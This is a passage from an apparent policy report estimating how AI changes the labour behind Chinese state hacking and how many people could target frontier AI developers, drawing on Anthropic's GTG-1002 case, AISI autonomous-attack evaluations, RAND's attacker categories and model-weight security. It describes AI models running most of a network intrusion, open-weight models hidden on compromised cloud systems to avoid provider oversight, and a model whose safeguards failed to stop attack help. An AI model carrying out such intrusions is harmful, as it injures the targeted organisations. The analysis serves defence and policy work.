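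GTG-1002's success rate doesn't show which column applies, because nobody knows how many targets operators working by hand would have broken into. If the "handful" of successful intrusions was five, the group got into one target in six. It would have lost nothing by using AI if manual operators would also have broken into five, and half its potential gain if they would have broken into ten.

Checking the model's claims also takes time. If checking added work equal to 10 percent of the original job, the multiplier at 90 percent automation would fall from ten to five. But Anthropic's estimate of the human share seems to include some of this checking already, so adding all of it would count that part twice.

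Anthropic's two timed examples give much higher figures. Dividing the AI's hours by the operator's minutes suggests that one person could keep 18 to 30 such tasks running at once. But the examples leave out choosing targets, building the system and recovering from failures, so 5 to 10 is a more realistic range for a whole operation, before allowing for extra failures.

### Work that operators don't do

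The multiplier applies only to the jobs that AI takes over. The next table uses the invented campaign from the section on elite researchers to show what happens if AI takes over some of the work inside victims' networks, or some of the translation and analysis as well. In both cases, the time for building the exploit and running servers is held constant.

| Work done by AI | Person-months for 100 victims | Person-months for 1,000 victims |
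|---|---|---|
| None | 172 | 1,542 |
| 80 percent of work inside networks | 132 | 1,142 |
| 80 percent of network work, translation and analysis | 52 | 342 |
| 90 percent of network work, translation and analysis | 37 | 192 |

In the second row, each operator does five times as much work, but the whole campaign needs only about a quarter less labour. The savings become large once AI also reads the files. In the last row, the same staff could handle eight times as many campaigns against 1,000 victims, but fewer than five times as many against 100, because the exploit takes a year regardless of the number of victims.

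GTG-1002 reportedly used AI for some of its analysis of stolen data, which bears on Lindsay's argument that China steals more than it can use. If a model can pick out the 10,000 documents worth reading from 100,000, stealing twice as many files might become worthwhile. But a model that overstates its findings could send analysts to the wrong documents, and turning a stolen design into a working product would be as hard as before.

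### What models can do without an operator

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests how far AI models get in a cyberattack without human help. One test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI built it because real attacks require long chains of actions that take human experts many hours, days or weeks.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the test. Anthropic unveiled it in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that in the first results, Mythos finished three runs out of ten and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished two. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in later tests, Mythos finished six and GPT-5.5 three. Mythos also completed a seven-step attack on a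 simulated industrial control system in three runs out of ten.

If a model succeeds six times in ten, an operator can rerun a failed attempt instead of calling in an expert. If runs were independent, three attempts would give a 94 percent chance of at least one success. The extra attempts use computing power rather than staff time. The AI news site The Decoder reported that the models got further through the test when they had larger budgets of tokens, the small units of text that models process. With 100 million tokens, the two best models averaged about 22 of the 32 steps.

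A real network would be harder to attack than the test networks, which have no defenders, no monitoring and no penalty for setting off alarms. There, a failed first run could alert the victim and ruin the second. The tests also start after the attacker has gained initial access. The results are good evidence that AI can do nearly all of one stage of an attack on a poorly protected network, but weak evidence about a whole attack.

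These abilities are also changing much faster than any headcount. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold a year. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling every eight months, or less than threefold a year. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI was unsure whether this was the start of a faster one. The hackers in GTG-1002 used models from 2025, so a multiplier based on their campaign is probably already too low for anyone with access to the best models.

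### Chinese models and other people's computers

Hackers who use a company's AI service leave records with that company, which can shut them out, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. They can avoid this by running open-weight models, which anyone can download. In September 2026 Google reported suspected activity by UNC6508, an alleged China-linked group that had spent years attacking academic, medical and military research institutions. The group appeared to have installed open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, explains that this gave the group free computing power and hid its requests from AI companies.

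The practice also removes a possible source of evidence about staffing. An AI company can at least count the accounts behind a campaign and see when they are active. If the model runs on the victim's machines, the victim holds that record and may not know about the intrusion. Some of UNC6508's earlier break-ins went unnoticed for more than a year.

Open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones, but the gap has narrowed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks about 36 to 55 percent as long as the leading models can. This would be a significant handicap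 in a 32-step attack but would matter little for routine scanning or translation.

The gap may be wider for the most difficult work. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that it performed well below the newest frontier models at developing exploits (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It did better than GLM-5.2 but could not reach the hardest levels of a test built from flaws in the Chrome browser, The Decoder reported. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

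These findings concern public models. A Chinese agency could have a better one that it keeps secret.

### The suggestion that China had its own Mythos years ago

In a CSIS commentary, Nikita Shah relayed the strongest claim of this kind, an unsourced suggestion that years ago China may have built an AI system for finding software flaws. She likened it to Mythos but described it as more scalable and more autonomous. If that is right, China's tools would be years ahead of America's.

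There is good evidence that China started early on automated hacking, in which programs rather than people find and exploit flaws. CSET counted at least seven Chinese competitions in the field since 2017. A team from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology won the first, and within two years the military was running its own. By 2021 a laboratory under the PLA's Equipment Development Department was also hosting one. CSET expected the MSS to benefit from the technology too. An organisation with that much practice could have built useful tools before the public heard of Mythos, but a program that wins a contest on prepared software is much less capable than a model that finds and exploits flaws in widely used products.

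In early 2026 Qihoo 360 claimed that AI had gone from an "auxiliary tool to the core engine of vulnerability discovery", according to Insurance Journal (2026). It credited its system with finding nearly 1,000 vulnerabilities. Benincasa, whose study of bug bounty reports appears earlier, told SecurityWeek that the company's claims suggested abilities similar to those of Claude Mythos. Other experts thought the system sped up separate stages of research without matching Mythos's reasoning, and they disputed some of the vulnerabilities Qihoo 360 claimed, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*.

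Later in 2026 the company presented a model that its founder, Zhou Hongyi, called the "Chinese Mythos". The company claimed to have found 3,432 flaws, of which the government had confirmed 105, or 3 percent, according to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils "China's version of Mythos"*. The share may be low only because checking is slow. Zhou also acknowledged that his models were 20 to 30 percent less capable than American ones. He was launching a product and had good reason to claim parity, so his admission is evidence against the idea that China had been ahead for years, at least among companies.

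The behaviour of Chinese hackers also suggests that they lack a system better than Mythos. In September 2025 GTG-1002 risked exposure by using an American company's model, and a group that Google alleges is linked to China used Gemini for help with a far more basic system. Hackers with access to a system better than Mythos would have had little reason to do either. The PLA or the MSS could still be reserving one for a few trusted units, but the only public evidence for this is Shah's remark.

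### Whether AI favours numbers, skill or computing power

If China and the United States used AI equally well, the ratio between their operators would stay the same. Different levels of AI use would change the effective ratio:

effective ratio = ratio of operators × (1 − American AI share) ÷ (1 − Chinese AI share)

Eight to one is roughly the highest of the earlier estimates of the ratio of PLA to Cyber Mission Force operators. If AI does 80 percent of the work on both sides, the ratio of total work done is also eight to one. If AI does 90 percent for the Americans and 80 percent for the Chinese, that ratio is four to one, and with the shares reversed it is 16 to one. In these examples, a ten-point difference in AI's share of the work has the same effect as doubling or halving one side's operators.

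AI also weakens the argument that a state needs many competent teams to exploit newly published flaws quickly, because an operator could now automate much of that work. In one case Google investigated in 2026, a suspected criminal used AI agents to steal thousands of passwords and keys in less than six hours.

China's lower wages would also become less of an advantage. Replacing eight of ten operators with AI would save an American agency about $1.2 million a year at $150,000 each, and a Chinese bureau about $176,000 at i-Soon's pay rates. If computing power costs both the same, the side with higher wages would save more by using AI.

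AI's effect on the value of skill is harder to judge. Anthropic argues that AI has closed the gap between state hackers and individuals, which would help a large force of average recruits more than a small expert one. But it also found that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Models sometimes invent results, and an inexperienced operator who can start 20 attacks may not be able to notice when something is wrong. Experts probably keep their advantage in exploiting the best-protected products while they have the better models, but recent progress has been so fast that this advantage may not last.

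The case for computing power is stronger, because models got further in the AISI tests when they could process more text. But an attacker's computing power need not match its country's. UNC6508 apparently ran its models on its victims' machines, and the French-speaking hacktivist used stolen access keys for a month. Some attackers are short of computing power, because black-market prices for compromised AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, according to Morris. Access to the best models may matter even more than computing power, which makes the companies that train them more attractive targets.

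China has reason to worry about its position in AI-assisted intrusion. Ferren and colleagues estimate that the United States leads in AI by only months, but at the current pace the length of task a model can complete can double in a few months. That lead helps American hackers only if their agencies adopt the models quickly, and there is no public figure for how much of their work AI does.

### What to count instead of people

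A hacking unit can complete only as many intrusions as its scarcest resource allows. Suppose a unit has 50 operators who each work 1,600 hours a year, and an intrusion takes 400 operator-hours without AI. These figures and the other limits in the table are invented.

| Resource | Intrusions a year it allows |
|---|---|
| Operators without AI | 200 |
| Operators when AI does 90 percent of their work | 2,000 |
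| Exploits, stolen passwords and other ways in | 900 |
| Computing power | 700 |
| Analysts who can use the stolen data | 500 |

Without AI the unit manages 200 intrusions a year, and doubling the number of operators would double that to 400. AI makes each operator ten times as productive, but the unit's output rises only 2.5 times, to 500, because analysts become the limit. Hiring more operators would then add nothing. If AI also made the analysts three times as productive, output would rise to 700, where computing power would become the limit.

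AI-assisted intrusion makes the number of operators a worse guide to how many networks a unit can work in at once. A better guide would combine the number of people who can approve and check the AI's work, the supply of usable exploits, the quality of the available models and the computing power to run them. In a crisis, a state could also expand its operations faster by adding computing power than by training militia members, provided it had enough experienced people to supervise the extra attacks.

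Most of these resources are even harder to observe than people. Floor space could become more misleading, because a unit might replace desks with servers or rent computing power elsewhere. Counts of intrusions and tracked groups would also become less useful. Anthropic warns that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an attack, so a security company might mistake two students for a state unit, or one unit's many automated campaigns for the work of several groups.

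The most useful new evidence would be the ratio of human decisions to AI activity in each campaign. AI companies have it in their usage logs, at least for hackers who use their services. Anthropic published two timed examples and a single range for GTG-1002. Publishing the same figures for a few dozen campaigns, with the number of accounts behind each, would give researchers a multiplier based on more than one case.

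## How much could be aimed at a few AI developers

The Chinese state might assign only a tiny share of its hackers to any one frontier AI developer, meaning one of the few companies that train the most capable AI models. No public record gives the number for any AI company, but a few cases give a rough idea of how many people have worked on other valuable targets.

### How many people past operations used

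In 2020 American prosecutors charged four members of the PLA's 54th Research Institute with breaking into Equifax, a credit reporting agency, and stealing personal data on about 145 million Americans. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud*, the campaign lasted three months. The four allegedly got in through a flaw in the software behind Equifax's online dispute page and spent several weeks working out how its databases were organised. They ran about 9,000 queries, or roughly 25 a day each. If they worked on nothing else during those three months, the theft took one person-year.

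Stealing aircraft engine technology took much longer. Prosecutors allege that from January 2010 to May 2015 the MSS's Jiangsu department tried to steal the technology for an airliner turbofan engine that a French and an American company were developing together. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal* identifies two intelligence officers, five hackers and two recruited employees of the French company. They targeted at least six companies. If the seven officers and hackers had worked full time throughout, their work would total about 37 person-years.

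The difference probably reflects what the hackers wanted. They had to copy Equifax's databases only once, while the engine know-how was spread across several companies and kept changing. AI developers hold both kinds of asset. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are files that a thief could copy once. The research ideas behind the model are spread across code, documents and people's heads.

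Indictments show only the minimum number of people involved. Prosecutors charge people they can identify and link to a crime, and they rarely have reason to name the analysts who read the stolen files or the managers who approved the budget. The U.S. Department of Justice charged two men from APT10, a group active from about 2006 to 2018 that clearly had more than two members. Both men worked for a company in Tianjin and acted with the local MSS bureau. If the four people charged over the Equifax breach were a fifth of those involved, the total was 20.

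Indictments can also overstate effort, because the people they name may have had other work. Zhang Zhang-Gui, one of the five hackers in the engine case, allegedly also helped a friend with a private hacking scheme.

The largest public estimate of the number of people behind a single campaign concerns Russia. In 2020, investigators found that hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to Orion, a network management product made by SolarWinds, and that 18,000 organisations had received it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told CBS News that his company estimated that "certainly more than 1,000" engineers had probably worked on the attacks (SiliconANGLE, 2021).

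There are good reasons to doubt this figure. Microsoft could see the code and some of the intrusions but not the attackers' staff, so the number is an impression. The hackers rewrote 4,032 lines of Orion's code, about four for each of 1,000 engineers. Most of the engineers would therefore have had to do other work, such as choosing among the 18,000 organisations and breaking further into the best ones. That is possible, since Smith was talking about all the attacks and not only the tampered update. But Microsoft sells security products, and a failure to spot the attack looks more excusable if the attacker was huge.

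### RAND's categories

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND sorted hacking operations into five categories by the people, time and money behind them, and gave rough figures for each.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| 2 | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hacker working alone |
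| 3 | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal gang, or an insider with far fewer resources |
| 4 | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | Standard operation by a leading state |
| 5 | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | Top-priority operation by a leading state |

According to the same scale, the most capable states can run more than 100 category 4 operations a year but run only a handful in category 5.

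These figures are planning assumptions rather than measurements. RAND developed them with experts "to roughly classify" operations, and the round numbers suggest that nobody counted staff. Each category describes operations "comparable to" a given number of people, so a smaller team with excellent tools could belong in category 5. The experts also agreed much less about what the strongest attackers could do than about what weaker ones could do.

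As a consistency check, 100 operations a year with 100 people each would occupy 10,000 people. That is a plausible fifth of the 50,000 hackers implied by a narrow reading of Wray's ratio, but a country with only 10,000 hackers in total would have to share staff between operations.

RAND's report also says that Wray implied a Chinese workforce of more than 175,000 hackers, far more than the narrow reading allows. It cites this number as one sign of how much states invest, alongside 231 cyber operations that American spy agencies carried out in 2011, but the five categories do not depend on it.

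Money is unlikely to be China's main constraint, and a Chinese agency might run out of suitable people long before it ran out of money. Employing 1,000 people for three years at i-Soon's typical wage of $22,000 a year would cost $66 million, less than 7 percent of the category 5 budget. The rest could pay for exploits, equipment and bribes. At $150,000 a year each, the same staff would cost $450 million.

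*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a later RAND report, reproduced all five categories unchanged. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI developers against the most capable states, also assumed an attacker with 1,000 people and up to $1 billion.

One person can do more now than in 2024, however. In August and September 2026, Chinese-speaking attackers used AI to run 25 operations against at least 19 organisations and got into or took data from ten, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026). Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, think that one operator or a small team ran the campaign. Its headcount would put it in one of the lower categories, despite its reach. But the attackers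 mostly used familiar flaws, and the researchers concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks without making them more complex. AI may therefore let a small team attack many more targets without giving it the skills that RAND assumed for category 5.

### An estimate of people per developer

A simple formula converts a national total into a number for each developer:

people per developer = total force × share working on foreign intrusion × share the state could reassign ÷ number of developers

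Every input to the table is an assumption, including the five developers and the equal split between them. The totals roughly span the earlier estimates of how many state hackers China has. The second row leaves out people who mainly watch Chinese citizens or protect domestic networks.

| | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total force | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Share working on foreign intrusion | 20 percent | 20 percent | 40 percent |
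| Share of those the state could reassign | 2 percent | 5 percent | 10 percent |
| People reassigned | 40 | 500 | 4,000 |
| **People per developer** | **8** | **100** | **800** |

The high case is 100 times the low case. Even in the low case, the number of people targeting each developer is twice the number prosecutors charged over the Equifax breach.

These figures count staff of every kind, so far fewer people would work inside a developer's network. Operators were 5 percent of the staff in the first section's invented agency and may have been 30 percent or more at i-Soon. The middle case's 100 people could therefore include anywhere from five operators to several dozen.

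To see which input matters most, the next table starts from the middle case and changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Range | People per developer |
|---|---|---|
| Total force | 10,000 to 100,000 | 20 to 200 |
| Share working on foreign intrusion | 20 to 40 percent | 100 to 200 |
| Share reassigned | 2 to 10 percent | 40 to 200 |
| Number of developers targeted | 10 to 1 | 50 to 500 |

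Over these ranges, the total force affects the result more than either percentage does. But the range for the share reassigned is too narrow, given how little anyone knows about it. If the share could be anything from 0.5 to 50 percent, the result would run from 10 to 1,000 people per developer. Building a larger force takes years, while the leadership could change the share assigned to AI companies with an order. It could also concentrate those people on one company if it wanted that company's model, rather than split them evenly.

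Uncertainty about the size of the total force matters less for whether China could mount one serious operation than for how many it could run at once. A 100-person operation against one developer, RAND's category 4, would take 5 percent of the people working on foreign intrusion in the low case, 1 percent in the middle case and 0.25 percent in the high case, all of which are feasible. A 1,000-person category 5 operation would take 50 percent, 10 percent and 2.5 percent, respectively.

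### What makes concentration difficult

Chinese hacking is divided among bureaus that may not cooperate, so 100 people aimed at one developer might be five teams of 20. If the teams didn't share what they learned, each would have to map the same network, so together they would accomplish less than a single team of 100. But the developer would have to stop five separate attempts.

The best exploit developers are also scarce. If all 30 to 80 elite researchers in the earlier rough estimate dropped their other work to target five AI developers, there would be six to 16 researchers for each. The state would also need analysts who understand machine learning well enough to recognise a valuable idea in stolen research, and AI companies compete to hire the same people.

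Work on other targets would suffer too, and the agencies in charge of it would have reason to resist losing staff.

Crowding limits how many people can usefully work inside one network. Suppose each operator has a 1 percent chance per month of doing something that the defenders notice, and that these chances are independent. The chance that the defenders notice at least one of them within a month is:

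chance of detection = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

where *n* is the number of operators. With four operators it is 4 percent, with 20 it is 18 percent, and with 100 it is 63 percent. The 1 percent is invented, but the pattern would hold for any fixed risk per operator. An attacker would therefore do better to keep a few people inside the network and use the others to look for flaws, run servers and read stolen files.

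A larger staff also makes leaks more likely. In the engine case, Zhang allegedly gave malware from the state campaign to his friend Li Xiao, who used it against a San Diego technology company for more than a year and a half. The state campaign also targeted that company, so Li's attacks could have drawn attention to the campaign. In an operation against a frontier AI developer, a similar leak could end access that the state had taken years to gain.

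### What makes concentration easier

Beijing can set priorities from the top, and its intelligence chief is paying attention to American AI. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of the MSS, identified Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking capabilities (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, The Record). Chen described the models as a risk to China's infrastructure but did not claim that anyone had used them against it. His statements show that he regards these models as important, but not that he has ordered anyone to steal them.

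Contractors let the state add people without moving its own officers. The middle case assumes 100 people per developer, which is about the size of i-Soon, so five contracts with similar companies would supply the headcount. But i-Soon apparently couldn't develop its own exploits, so a state relying on such companies might have to supply the tools.

Shared tools also reduce the number of people needed. A team of 20 with access to a national stock of exploits could be more dangerous than 100 people without it.

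Insiders can replace many hackers. Prosecutors allege that in January 2014, Tian Xi infected one of the French engine maker's computers with malware that an MSS officer had given him. A month later, foreign law enforcement told the company about malware on its systems. Gu Gen, who ran IT and security at its Suzhou office, warned the conspirators, and that same day they tried to delete an internet domain that could have led investigators to them.

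Insiders could be even more valuable at an AI developer, because an employee can explain a research idea in a short conversation without copying a file. The experts at a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consistently ranked human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planting job candidates, as the greatest threat to AI research secrets. No estimate of the number of China's hackers would include the insiders or the officers who recruit them.

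Hackers can also reach a developer's AI work through a supplier, without breaking into the developer itself. Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, reported two breaches in October 2026, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026). In the first, hackers used the company's internal credentials to reach customer accounts, including some datasets and partly built AI models. In the second, they broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's equipment and got tens of thousands of files. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers, so the case is not evidence about China.

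### Evidence that China targets AI companies

In September 2026 Google reported that Chinese hackers were targeting proprietary AI research and models, both at AI labs and at organisations that use AI in government, healthcare and other sectors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations*. This is the most direct public evidence that Chinese hackers want what AI developers have. But targeting can include failed attempts, and evidence of it doesn't show how many people were involved.

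A widely reported phishing campaign, which Proofpoint attributed to the China-aligned group TA419, is weaker evidence. *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) describes emails sent from 8 July 2026 that invited people to join a fake committee on AI policy. The hackers first posed as a former White House official, Lynne Edwards Parker, then sent links to a fake login page. Despite the headline, the recipients described in the article were AI experts at universities, think tanks and law firms, not employees of AI companies.

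The hackers in this campaign also impersonated an Anthropic employee, according to Stan (2026), *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*. RBC-Ukraine's *Spies Under the Mask of Anthropic* reports that the message was sent in February 2026 and asked a think-tank analyst for feedback on the military use of Claude. Proofpoint found no confirmed break-ins. The group may have wanted to know what Washington would do about AI exports, which it could learn without access to a developer's network.

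Seven of the 19 organisations in the AI-run campaign that Unit 42 investigated were in semiconductors and advanced manufacturing. Unit 42 had moderate confidence that the operation was collecting intelligence for China. The attackers had given the AI the addresses and shared passwords for remote access at several sites of one supplier of chip-making equipment, so someone had studied the company beforehand. The campaign shows interest in the companies that make the hardware AI depends on, but it doesn't show an attack on an AI developer.

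These cases cannot show whether Chinese hackers have broken into a frontier AI developer. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted for its 2024 report said most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Much of what American officials describe as Chinese theft of AI is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. The company sends the stronger model a huge number of questions through an ordinary account, often in breach of the terms of service. Unlike intrusion, this does not require entering the developer's network, and the company does not obtain the stronger model's weights.

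In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The government could be aware of this without directing it, so the advisory is not a reason to count these companies' staff as state hackers.

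Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). At the peak, over 3,500 accounts sent nearly three million exchanges a day, or about 850 each. Software can send that many with very few people involved, so the volume is weak evidence of staff numbers.

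Distillation might also affect how many hackers the state assigns to AI developers. If Chinese companies can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers, stealing the weights becomes less urgent. But developers can block accounts and withhold their best models from the public, which would make theft more attractive.

### Why a developer's defences matter more than the FBI ratio

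Neither headcount in Wray's 50-to-1 ratio determines whether an intruder can get into one company. If China had 10,000 hackers instead of 50,000, the ratio would fall to 10 to 1, but the state could still put 100 people on a single developer.

The developer has more control over its own risk. Suppose each attempt to steal its model has a 10 percent chance of success, independent of the others. Ten attempts would then have a 65 percent chance of at least one success, and five would have a 41 percent chance. If better security cut the chance per attempt to 1 percent, ten attempts would have a 10 percent chance of at least one success, and the attacker would need about 105 attempts to get back to 65 percent. In practice the attempts would not be independent, since attackers learn from failure and defenders learn from attacks.

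Some defences make the number of attackers almost irrelevant. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping a model's weights on an isolated network and physically limiting how much data can leave the enclave that holds them. RAND estimated in 2024 that the weights of leading models took up terabytes. If a model's weights fill two terabytes and the connection can carry only one gigabyte a day, copying them all would take 2,000 days, however many hackers the attacker had. An attacker with more people might still find a way around the limit, for example by bribing someone to carry out a disk.

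Such limits do much less to protect research ideas, which may fit on a single page. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing this knowledge so that few employees know all of it, but they warn that the strictest measures would reshape how a company works and might require government help. Companies that compete on speed have a reason to avoid such measures.

It is unclear how close any developer is to stopping a top-priority state operation. Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of a frontier AI system and defend it against such an operation. Nevo was arguing for a government programme to build a facility that could. The task force behind the draft standard aims to make that level of protection possible by 2028 or 2029.

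Anthropic's published security standard at the end of 2025 covered state-sponsored programmes that used broad, untargeted techniques, but not those that devised new methods of attack, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The standard would probably not have covered a team of 100 people targeting one company for a year. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

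The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees could give even an amateur a way to get at research secrets. A developer with such weaknesses could lose its secrets to one person, regardless of the size of China's force.

Law enforcement can still help. Foreign investigators told the French engine maker about the malware on its systems, but the company's head of IT in Suzhou passed the warning to the hackers. The last intrusion prosecutors described in the campaign ended in May 2015, when a company in Oregon found and removed the malware.
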